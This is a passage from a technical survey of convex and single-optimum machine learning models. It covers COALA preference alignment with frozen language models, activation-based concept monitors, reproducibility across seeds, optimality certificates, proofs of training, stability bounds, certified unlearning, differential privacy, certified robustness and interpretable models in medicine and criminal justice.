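COALA's proof of convexity depends on treating "the preferred response wins" as a single yes-or-no event, so that the rejected response's probability is one minus the preferred one's. If each response had its own activations and its own probability σ(θ·h), and the loss compared the logarithms of the two probabilities, the objective would not be convex in general.

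Convexity does not guarantee COALA a unique optimum. As in other convex reformulations, the classifier's problem can have several solutions, and the problem itself depends on which patterns are randomly sampled. The final objective has no ridge penalty, so it may have many minimisers, or none if the hidden features separate the two classes. Each phase optimises only its own objective, so the hidden layer learned in the classification phase may not be the best one for the final loss.

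The paper compares COALA with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations. The table gives its main results for Llama-3.1-8B. EduFeedback is a set of synthetic conversations between students and tutors, IMDb consists of film reviews, and UltraFeedback contains general requests. The win rates are from AlpacaEval2, in which a language model compares responses with GPT-4's, with a correction for length. In the human study, 107 people chose the best of four responses, one each from COALA, DPO, supervised fine-tuning and another preference method.

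| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | COALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute on EduFeedback (TFLOPs) | 2,851 | 10,253 | 1,805 |
| Win rate, EduFeedback | 10.9% | 40.7% | 40.9% |
| Win rate, IMDb | 8.2% | 21.8% | 27.6% |
| Win rate, UltraFeedback | 7.4% | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| Human choices, EduFeedback | 16.6% | 28.8% | 39.1% |
| Human choices, IMDb | 12.4% | 24.8% | 42.7% |

COALA used 17.6% as much compute as DPO and ran on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. However, the evaluated models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and COALA's compute figure cannot include that step, which alone took 2,851 TFLOPs.

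The evidence on quality is favourable but limited. Each benchmark score is an average over only twenty questions per judge. In the human study, the 95% confidence intervals for COALA and DPO overlap on EduFeedback (30–48% and 20–37%) but not on IMDb. On MT-Bench, which also uses a language model as judge, Mistral-7B on EduFeedback scored 6.9 with COALA, down from 8.1 with supervised fine-tuning alone.

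In EduFeedback, the preferred response to each question is the tutor's immediate reply and the rejected response is the tutor's next reply in the same conversation, so the labels do not come from people's judgements. In one example, a student asks about Baroque and Romantic music, and the rejected response is about the history of conducting. A scorer can do well on such pairs by detecting whether a response addresses the question. Even a scorer that reached the optimum of this objective would be little help in choosing the better of two relevant answers.

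### How a frozen model produces different text

COALA optimises a preference score and leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so it uses the score to guide the choice of one token in every five. For that token, the frozen model proposes a handful of likely candidates. COALA appends each candidate to the text so far, runs the result through the frozen model, and computes the head's score. It rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, uses them to adjust the model's original probabilities, and draws a token.

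The head can therefore only shift the choice among continuations to which the frozen model already assigns high probability, so it cannot supply the start of a good answer if the model never generates it. The rescaling discards information about confidence, because the best and worst candidates get 1 and 0 even when their original scores are almost equal. The head is also trained on finished responses but has to score unfinished ones.

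None of these steps is part of the convex problem. The theorem concerns the scorer's weights, but the text a user sees also depends on the frozen model, the candidate limit, the strength of the guidance and random sampling, so the theorem does not guarantee the text's quality or safety. The approach also moves some computation from training to use, since scoring several candidates takes extra passes through the model.

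The COALA paper acknowledges that freezing the model limits what the head can change. It expects performance to suffer most when the activations lack the information that distinguishes the responses, as with fine points of creative writing, and when the task requires restructuring how the model generates language.

### Detecting concepts with feature machines

RFMs can also take the activations of a frozen network as inputs. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), published in *Science* in February 2026, does this with language models, using examples labeled for a concept. Each round fits a kernel ridge regression that predicts the labels from the activations, computes its AGOP, and uses the AGOP to transform the activations. The top eigenvectors of the final AGOP are the directions that best distinguish how strongly the concept is present.

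The researchers did this for hundreds of concepts and then built monitors for hallucinations and toxic content. Monitors based on the concept directions were more accurate than language models that judged the outputs directly. This is evidence that a network's activations can contain information about its output that a judge reading only the text misses or fails to use.

This kind of monitor has a weaker guarantee than a linear probe. Each kernel fit is unique, but the directions come from the AGOP loop, which has no general guarantee of finding the best ones. However, the monitor can detect concepts that depend non-linearly on the activations. The comparison with text-based judges supports using internal activations, but it doesn't show that the convex step is responsible for the advantage.

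### What a head inherits

Training a head to its global optimum makes the best use of the available features, but it cannot recover a distinction those features lack. The head receives only the features h(x) of an input x, so if h(x) = h(x′), every head gives x and x′ the same output. Suppose a frozen network produces the same activations for sincere and sarcastic praise, and one compliment in ten is sarcastic. Any classifier that uses those activations to detect sarcasm will get at least 10% of compliments wrong.

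With features from Llama-3.1-8B, COALA's scorer identified the preferred response in UltraFeedback 57.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The convex solver helped, since AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks, reached only 51.2% on the same features. The same convex procedure reached 62.3% with features from Dolphin-7B, another language model, and 53.8% with features from the much smaller GPT-2. Some of the remaining error may come from inconsistent labels or from the sampled patterns. But the frozen model clearly affects the result, and optimising the head further cannot make up for features that lack the necessary information.

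Features can also contain information that the head shouldn't use. If a network responds strongly to the length of a text, and longer responses happened to be preferred in the training data, the head will use length because that lowers its loss. The head also inherits the network's sensitivity to small changes in the input. If altering a few pixels moves the activations by a vector v, a linear head's score changes by w·v. A stronger ridge penalty can shrink w, though this usually lowers accuracy, and it doesn't change how far the activations move.

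The final model can also depend on the random initialization of the network that learned the features. If two training runs produce activations that differ only by a rotation or a reordering of units, ridge regression heads trained on them make identical predictions, because the penalty depends only on the length of w. If the runs learn different features, each head still has a unique optimum, but the two may predict differently on new inputs. Reproducing such a model therefore requires the frozen network, because the data and the head's objective alone do not determine the result.

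A new head removes faults in the layers it replaces. Pasternak trained networks with 32% label noise until they overfitted and their test accuracy fell. Over the same period, a Laplace kernel regression on the first layer's outputs kept improving, and for ReLU networks it was at times 30 percentage points more accurate than the full network. The later layers had fitted the noise and the first layer had not, but noisier labels still made the first layer's features worse. The same kind of head was less accurate on first-layer features from networks trained with 32% noise than on those from networks trained with 16%, at every noise level tested.

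## Guarantees that follow from a single optimum

Single-optimum models often give up accuracy, but they come with guarantees that a user can check. Most of these rest on one inequality. Write the training objective as an average loss plus a ridge penalty,

F(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and is convex in w. Because the loss is an average here, λ corresponds to λ/n in the earlier ridge formulas. F is strongly convex with constant λ. Writing out the definition of strong convexity once from w to the optimum w\* and once in the other direction, and adding the two, gives

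(∇F(w) − ∇F(w\*))·(w − w\*) ≥ λ‖w − w\*‖².

The gradient at w\* is zero, and the left-hand side is at most ‖∇F(w)‖·‖w − w\*‖, so

‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖/λ.

The gradient at any candidate w therefore limits its distance from the optimum, even if nobody has computed the optimum.

### Retraining gives the same model

Suppose two analysts minimise F on the same data with different algorithms and starting points, and both stop once the gradient norm is below 10⁻⁶. With λ = 0.01, each analyst's weights are within 0.0001 of w\*, so the two sets of weights differ by at most 0.0002. If no feature vector is longer than 1, their predictions also differ by at most 0.0002 on any input.

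Deep networks have no such bound, and researchers have measured how much retrained networks differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one pre-trained starting point. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. For each network, they counted how many of 100 test images a verifier could prove robust, meaning that changing each pixel by up to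 ε cannot alter the network's answer.

| Networks differing in seed | Ordinary accuracy (standard deviation) | Harder test | Result (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50s | 75.9% (0.1) | Accuracy on pixelated photos | 19.7% (2.4) |
| 30 BiTs | 86.2% (0.1) | Accuracy on altered-contrast photos | 46.2% (1.9) |
| 10 MNIST networks | 99.5% (0.06) | Proved robust at ε = 0.007 | 54.3% (28.9) |
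| 10 Mars networks | about 84% (0.2) | Proved robust at ε = 0.0009 | 39.1% (11.8) |

Standard test accuracy barely predicted which ResNet-50 would perform best on corrupted photos. D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medicine. The performance of ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities for every familiar camera type, but their reliability differed clearly on the new one.

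The spread of 28.9 points on MNIST depends partly on the ε at which Le and Cao measured it. The average share of images proved robust falls from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so near 0.007 a slight difference between networks changes the result for many images. Le and Cao also stopped training each network at a preset test accuracy, which made the accuracies more alike. The verifier had five minutes per image, so some of the spread may come from how easy each network is to verify. Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences on MNIST, because when Le and Cao split the images in half, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97. On the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.31, so a network that looks robust on one set of images may not be robust on another.

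For language models, the average loss hardly depends on the random seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts its standard deviation across seeds at about 0.008 for models with 300 million parameters. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained the Pythia language models 45 more times, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found the course of training highly consistent apart from a few outliers.

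Individual skills vary more from seed to seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten seeds at each of the same five sizes on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. All ten models learned to do this at each of the two largest sizes, but some models at smaller sizes never did. The skill appeared abruptly, at a point in training that depended on the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition fall into a high-scoring or a low-scoring group on longer problems, depending on the seed. Since larger models learned the skills more reliably, these results may overstate the variation in today's much larger models.

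A developer can repeat a training run exactly without convexity by recording the seed and making the hardware add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for a language model with 7 billion parameters, though some ways of splitting a larger model across chips add far more. Convexity also makes the result independent of the seed, so a developer cannot pick a favourable seed.

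The ambiguity in the data that lets networks differ remains even when the optimum is unique. In the earlier example with two identical temperature columns, ridge regression splits the weight equally every time, so every retrained model makes the same error if one sensor fails. Networks trained from different seeds might give different predictions, which would reveal the problem. With a convex model, an analyst has to look for the other near-optimal models (the Rashomon set).

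### Checking a model without retraining it

The same inequality lets an inspector check a finished model. The earlier logistic regression with two examples had the objective 2 log(1 + e⁻ʷ) + 0.05w², which is strongly convex with constant 0.1. If a developer reports w = 2.13, the gradient there is about 0.0006, so the optimum is within 0.006 of the reported value. For a million examples with 1,000 features each, computing the gradient takes one pass through the data, or about two billion multiplications, regardless of how long training took.

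To run the check, the inspector needs the training data, the feature map and λ. The check doesn't show whether the data are suitable or whether the developer tried fifty values of λ and kept the most convenient. It also becomes weaker as λ shrinks. With λ = 10⁻⁶, a gradient norm of 10⁻⁶ guarantees only that the trained parameters are within a distance of 1 of the optimum.

The lasso has no gradient wherever a weight is zero, so it needs another certificate, the duality gap. Take any vector θ whose inner product with every feature column is at most λ in size. For every w,

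½‖y − Aw‖² ≥ θ·(y − Aw) − ½‖θ‖² and λ‖w‖₁ ≥ θ·Aw.

Adding these shows that the lasso objective is at least θ·y − ½‖θ‖². A candidate's objective therefore exceeds the optimum by at most the gap between that objective and this lower bound.

In the lasso example with duplicated temperature columns, y = 2a, ‖a‖² = 10 and λ = 1. A candidate with weights 0.9 and 0.9 has an objective of 2.0 and leaves a residual of 0.2a. The residual's inner product with each column is 2, which exceeds the limit of λ = 1, so we halve the residual to get θ = 0.1a. This gives a lower bound of 2 − 0.05 = 1.95, so the candidate's objective is above the optimum by at most the gap of 0.05. The weights (1.9, 0) and (0, 1.9) both have a gap of zero, so the gap can confirm that the developer reached the optimal objective value, but not which solution they found. If the objective is λ-strongly convex, a candidate with gap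 G is also within √(2G/λ) of the optimal weights.

Zeger and Pilanci count such certificates among the advantages of convex reformulations of neural networks, because they also provide a stopping criterion for the solver. If the solver uses only a sample of activation patterns, the certificate applies only to the sampled problem.

### Proofs of training for deep networks

A small gradient does not prove that a deep network is close to optimal. Even the single ReLU unit from the first section has a zero gradient at a point far from optimal. A developer can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the network was trained with a particular procedure, without revealing the data or the weights.

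*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, Kaizen, and reports tests on an image network with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof takes about a tenth of a second, no matter how long the training was. But producing the proof takes 22 minutes per training step, so proving a run of 100,000 steps would take more than four years.

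According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the largest models for which anyone has proved a training step correct have about 13 billion parameters, and that step used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Existing systems also replace floating-point arithmetic with a simpler kind, so they verify a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

They propose that the developer publish cryptographic fingerprints of the data, the initial weights and the intermediate results, while devices on the network cables independently record the traffic between machines. An auditor would then pick training steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that those steps followed the declared procedure. In June 2026, they estimated that this would cost the developer 2% to 10% of the training budget and that a working prototype was about 36 months away. They have not built the system,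 and they list thirteen open problems.

A valid proof of a training run doesn't stop a developer from training with many seeds and proving only the run that produced the most convenient behaviour. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan et al., 2025) raises this objection and, for convex models, proves instead that the weights are close to the optimum. The size of the statement to prove then doesn't depend on the number of training steps, and the developer gains nothing by picking a seed.

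### How much one example can matter

The inequality also limits the influence of any single training example. Suppose we replace one example and train again. At the old optimum, the gradient of the new objective is

(1/n)(∇ℓ_new − ∇ℓ_old),

because everything else cancels. If no example's loss gradient is longer than L, this has length at most 2L/n. Dividing by λ shows that the optimum moves by at most

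2L/(λn),

and the loss on any input changes by at most 2L²/(λn). For logistic regression with feature vectors no longer than 1, L is 1. With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.01, replacing one example changes the loss on any input by at most 0.02.

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) uses this property, called uniform stability, to bound the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. The training loss underestimates the loss on new data because the model was fitted to the training examples. If we swap a training example for a new one from the same distribution and retrain, the new example becomes part of the training set and the old one becomes unseen data. The expected gap therefore equals the average change in loss that such a swap causes, which is at most 2L²/(λn).

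*Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* gives a bound of the same form for kernel methods with losses such as the hinge. Squared loss requires bounded labels and features, because otherwise its gradient can be arbitrarily large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that stability bounds have an advantage over older theory because they concern only the model that training returns and need not cover every model in the class.

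The usefulness of the bound depends on λ. With λ = 1/n, the bound is 2L², which is useless because it does not shrink as n grows. A large λ pulls the weights towards zero. This makes the gap small, because a model that does not depend on its training data has no generalisation gap, but it also raises the training loss.

For models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the known bounds depend on the length of training. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) sets them side by side. If the loss is convex, the possible change is at most

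(2L²/n) Σₜ ηₜ,

where ηₜ is the size of step t and no step exceeds 2/β. The constant β limits how fast the gradient can change. If the loss is not convex and the step sizes shrink at least as fast as c/t, the bound after T steps is

((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1))·(2cL²)^(1/(βc + 1))·T^(βc/(βc + 1)).

Suppose a model trains on a million examples for ten million steps of size c/t, with cL² = 1. If βc = 1, the convex bound is about 0.00003 and the non-convex bound is about 0.009. If βc = 9, the non-convex bound is 2.4, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Deep networks usually train with steps larger than c/t, so the non-convex bound often doesn't apply to them.

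*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (October 2026) describes uniform stability as usually intractable to compute for deep networks, since it involves every possible dataset and test input, and proposes quantities that can be certified from a particular sample instead. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) studies deep networks that fit the data exactly with the smallest possible weights. Its guarantee relies on a stable sub-network, and its bound on the trained network's variance shrinks to zero as the number of training examples n grows only if that sub-network's instability falls faster than 1/√n. Ordinary training is not guaranteed to find networks of this kind.

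### Tracing a prediction to its examples

For ridge regression, we can calculate exactly what would happen without a given example. With the earlier objective ½‖Aw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖², let a_i be the feature vector of example i and r_i = y_i − w·a_i its residual. Define its leverage as

h_i = a_iᵀ(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹a_i.

A model trained without example i would miss it by exactly r_i/(1 − h_i).

Suppose three training examples have a single feature, x = 1, 2 and 2, and labels 1, 2 and 5. With λ = 1, AᵀA + λ is 10 and Aᵀy is 15, so w = 1.5. The model predicts 3 for the third example, which leaves a residual of 2, and that example's leverage is 4/10. If the model were trained without the third example, its error on that example would be 2/(1 − 0.4), or 3.33. Retraining on the other two examples gives w = 5/6, a prediction of 1.67 and the same error of 3.33.

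One fit therefore gives all n leave-one-out errors. Choosing λ by these errors doesn't require randomly shuffling the data, so two analysts who compare the same candidate values will choose the same λ.

Other losses have no exact formula for the effect of removing an example, but influence functions approximate it as a change in the weights of H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(w), where i is the removed example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed objective at the optimum. In the ridge example this gives −0.4, while the true change is −0.67. The approximation is the true change multiplied by 1 − h_i, which is 0.6 here but close to 1 in a large dataset where no example has much leverage.

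Koh and Liang brought influence functions into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Their derivation assumes a strictly convex objective and a model at its minimum, and deep networks violate both assumptions. Retraining a network with a different random seed also changes its predictions, sometimes more than removing one training example does. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae and colleagues (2022) found that for networks, influence functions approximate the effect of removing an example while keeping the model near its current predictions, not the effect of retraining without it.

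Recent work has narrowed this gap by fixing the seed and data order of the training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through an entire deterministic training run to calculate how each example's weight affects the final model. Its estimates closely match the results of actual retraining, whereas estimates from earlier methods often correlated only weakly with those results. The estimates apply only to that seed and data order, unless the model is strongly convex, in which case they apply to any training run that reaches the optimum.

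### Removing data and keeping it private

A person who withdraws consent for the use of their data may want its influence removed from a model. Retraining without the data achieves this but can take a lot of computation. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo et al., 2020) defines a standard that takes less computation to meet. After removal, the probability of obtaining any given set of models must be within a factor of e^ε of its probability under retraining from scratch.

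Their method for linear models takes a single Newton step, which uses the second derivatives of the objective without the removed example. For ridge regression this step is exact. In the three-example case, the second derivative without the third example is 6 and the change is −4/6, as retraining gave. For other losses a small error remains. If γ limits how fast the loss's curvature changes and no feature vector is longer than 1, the gradient of the new average objective after the step is at most about

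4γL²/(λ²n²).

For logistic regression with a million examples and λ = 0.01, γ is at most ¼, so this is at most 10⁻⁸. The updated model is then within 0.000001 of the retrained one, by the inequality at the start of the section. By comparison, the removal could have moved the weights by up to 0.0002.

Even a tiny gradient left after removal could reveal something about the deleted example. To hide this information, Guo and colleagues add a random linear term to the objective during the original training. Each removal adds a little error, and once the total exceeds what the random term can hide, the developer has to retrain.

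The method also works for a convex head on a frozen network, provided the network was not trained on the data to be removed. For networks whose layers are all trained, *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee without assuming convexity. Its method fine-tunes the model on the remaining data while adding noise, which gradually masks the influence of the removed data. The noise lowers accuracy, and the model needs further training to recover it.

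Differential privacy protects every example from the start. It requires that changing any one example alter the probability of any set of trained models by at most a factor e^ε. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2011), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, show how to achieve this for regularised convex models. The optimum moves by at most 2L/(λn) when one example changes, so it is enough to add a random vector b to the weights, with density proportional to

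exp(−ελn‖b‖/(2L)).

With d weights, the average length of b is 2Ld/(ελn). For 20 weights, λ = 0.01, L = 1 and ε = 1, this is 0.4 with 10,000 examples and 0.004 with a million. Their second method adds the randomness to the objective before training, as Guo and colleagues later did, and is usually more accurate. The original guarantee for this method assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

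Deep networks can be trained privately without convexity. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise at every step, so the privacy proof holds wherever the weights end up. Google used it in 2025 to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, with ε at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. By Google's account, its performance was similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Convexity still makes privacy simpler to prove and often reduces the loss in performance.

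### Convexity in the inputs

Convexity in the inputs, as opposed to the weights, gives a robustness guarantee that does not depend on how training went. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) applies it to problems in which attackers want to change the answer in only one direction. For example, a spammer wants the filter to accept a spam message, but nobody tries to make a legitimate message look like spam.

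Their classifier assigns x to the sensitive class, such as spam, when g(φ(x)) > 0. Here φ is a simple fixed feature map and g is a neural network that is convex in its inputs. To make g convex, they use ReLU units and forbid negative weights between hidden layers. A convex function lies on or above its tangent plane, so for any change δ to the input,

g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + ∇g(φ(x))·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)).

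If φ stretches distances by at most a factor K, the last term can lower the score by at most K‖∇g(φ(x))‖‖δ‖. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < g(φ(x))/(K‖∇g(φ(x))‖).

This formula holds for several ways of measuring the size of a change, if one measures the gradient with the matching (dual) norm.

In one dimension, let φ(x) = x and g(x) = x² − 1. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary is 2. There is no such formula for the other class. At x = 0 the score is −1 and the slope is zero, but the score becomes positive beyond x = 1 because a convex function can rise above its tangent.

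Computing a radius for a small photograph of a cat or dog takes about two thousandths of a second, compared with almost six seconds for randomised smoothing, a common alternative that classifies many noisy copies of the input. On images made from the bytes of malware files, a radius of r in the sum of absolute changes means that altering any r bytes cannot disguise the file. Pfrommer and colleagues caution that an attacker can reorder unrelated instructions, which changes more bytes than the certificate covers.

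The restriction on g can reduce accuracy. In distinguishing cats from dogs, the feature-convex classifier was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the most accurate certified method tested, although that method's certificates use a different measure of distance.

Training remains non-convex, so it can miss the best fit. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that some input-convex network classifies every cat and dog in the training set correctly, but the one they trained, without the feature map, reached only 73.4% accuracy on that set. They pose finding a network with perfect training accuracy as an open problem. Training a single-optimum model would find the best fit, but the resulting classifier may not be convex in its inputs and so may not have this certificate.

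Convex training can still promote robustness if the objective includes the attack. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, the worst change of length r lowers an example's margin by exactly r‖w‖, so the loss becomes

max(0, 1 − y w·x + r‖w‖),

which is convex in w. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, extend this idea to two-layer networks whose units compute a quadratic function. On a small breast cancer dataset, their network still classified 76% of test cases correctly under a strong attack, while one trained without the attack in its objective fell to 15%. The attack was a simple one-step method, so a better one might do more damage. A robust training objective does not by itself certify new inputs, but Kuelbs and colleagues also derive a convex problem that computes the exact distance from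 an input to the decision boundary of such a network.

### Errors that retraining repeats

All these guarantees can hold for a model that is wrong. On Long and Servedio's dataset with randomly flipped labels, the gradient at the optimum is zero, so an inspector would approve the model, yet it misclassifies half of the clean examples. The removal methods could take out the mislabelled examples, but only after somebody has identified them. Bounding the influence of one example also helps little when a tenth of the labels are wrong.

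Reaching the optimum also does not help if the objective measures the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that a widely used American health algorithm predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Minimising the error in predicted cost more exactly would not have corrected this.

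D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which the wrong feature predicts the label in the training data. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they found suspicious. Since the ink predicts the label in such data, a convex model with access to it would use it too, as would every retrained copy.

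The generalisation bound assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With plenty of data and a negligible penalty, least squares finds the line y = x − 1/6, which is off by at most 1/6 in that range. At x = 10, the line predicts 9.8 instead of the correct value of 100.

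## When a single optimum makes a model interpretable

Convex models have a reputation for being easy to interpret, and Zeger and Pilanci count this among the benefits of rewriting neural networks as convex problems. The reputation comes mostly from linear and additive models with a modest number of meaningful inputs. People can interpret these models because each input contributes separately to the prediction, not because training them is usually a convex problem.

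### Reading points and curves

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a sparse linear model with five terms that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Having two or more prior arrests adds a point, as does being 18 to 24 at release, while being 40 or older subtracts one. The other two terms also concern prior arrests. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance offence, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1%. If released at 30, the same person would score 1 and have a predicted risk of 50%. Anyone can check this by hand and see that the model leaves out factors such as the seriousness of the latest crime.

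An additive model has a curve for each input instead of points. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, tells the history of the best-known example. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

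Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home the people who most needed treatment. The project chose logistic regression over neural networks. Both had learned the pattern, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma in the logistic regression and change it. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for example about pregnant women.

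Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from the study. It had 46 inputs and ten extra terms for pairs of inputs. The asthma effect was visible at once. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original researchers had not noticed. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to about 50 and reaches 0.35 at 86. With everything else equal, an 86-year-old's predicted odds of dying are therefore e⁰·⁶², or about 1.9, times those of a 40-year-old. The odd shape of the heart rate curve exposed a quirk in the data. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was zero, meaning normal or not measured, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

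A doctor can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero. Each term averages zero over the training data, so removing one does not bias the model's predictions overall. Deleting the asthma column and retraining may work less well, because related inputs such as chronic lung disease could take over part of the effect.

Repairing the model means deliberately moving it away from its optimum. Caruana (2022) points out in a talk that the original model works well for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. The training objective is the same in both cases, so we can't decide which model to use by checking which one reaches the optimum.

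Convex optimisation played little part in this success. Caruana and colleagues built their curves from boosted decision trees, averaged over 100 resampled versions of the data. Splines fitted by convex optimisation would also give curves that a doctor could inspect and edit.

### Rudin's case, and what it costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should use models like these instead of explaining a black box afterwards. Such an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. It cannot match the black box everywhere, or nobody would need the black box. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about one case in ten, and the user can't tell which.

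Even an accurate imitation can use different inputs from the original. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a linear model could use race to imitate a non-linear system that uses only those two. The linear model's weight on race is therefore poor evidence about how COMPAS works, though this doesn't establish that COMPAS is fair.

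Complexity also leads to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each one independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data whose inputs are already meaningful. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models and then correcting the data improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

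The pneumonia project is evidence on both sides. On one of its datasets, the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77, which is a large sacrifice for readability. On the dataset that Caruana and colleagues reanalysed, and on a larger one about patients who return to hospital within 30 days, additive models did as well as the alternatives tested:

| Model | AUROC, pneumonia deaths | AUROC, readmission |
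|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

But the readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read, so Caruana and colleagues sort them by how much each adds to one patient's risk and look at the top few.

Rudin's claim is most convincing for tables of this kind, where experts have already chosen useful inputs. Even there it does not always hold, since the best model in TabArena had on average 14% less error than the additive one. For photographs, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from the training images, such as the head of a blue jay. These may be easier to follow than ordinary networks, but they are still deep and their training is still non-convex.

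One of Rudin's policy proposals makes sense even if there is a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Any organisation that introduces a black-box model would have to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy they gain by accepting a model they can't interpret.

### A unique solution that nobody can read

Kernel ridge regression has exactly one solution, with one coefficient per training example. Trained on a million patients, it predicts a new patient's risk by adding up a million similarities, each multiplied by its coefficient. Someone who read every coefficient would still not know whether the model treats asthma as lowering risk. To find out, they would have to vary the asthma input and watch the prediction, as people do with neural networks.

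Beaglehole and colleagues offer the AGOP of their feature-learning kernel method as a built-in explanation, because its diagonal shows which inputs the prediction is most sensitive to. But each diagonal entry is an average of squared slopes, so it doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. The entry for asthma is the same whether asthma adds 0.5 to the risk score or subtracts 0.5. The diagonal would therefore show that asthma is important, but not whether the model makes the dangerous error of lowering the risk score for it.

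When a neural network has one input, the solution to its convex reformulation is a line with a few bends, which anyone can plot. For a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, though, each selected unit has about 786,000 weights. The reformulation makes the training problem easier to analyse, but the resulting network is no easier to read than if gradient descent had found the same weights.

### One optimum, several explanations

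Correlated inputs make individual weights misleading even in a small model. In the readmission study, the top four terms for one high-risk patient were counts of hospital visits: 40 in all, 19 in the last twelve months, 10 in the last six and 4 in the last three. They added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log-odds, which together triple the patient's odds of returning. This combined effect is easy to understand, but how it divides among the four terms means much less. A new visit raises all four counts, so the usual reading of a weight, as the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, does not apply.

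A ridge penalty makes the weights unique without removing this ambiguity. Suppose two blood tests and the outcome are all scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The tests have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and 0.8 with the outcome. Ridge regression minimises

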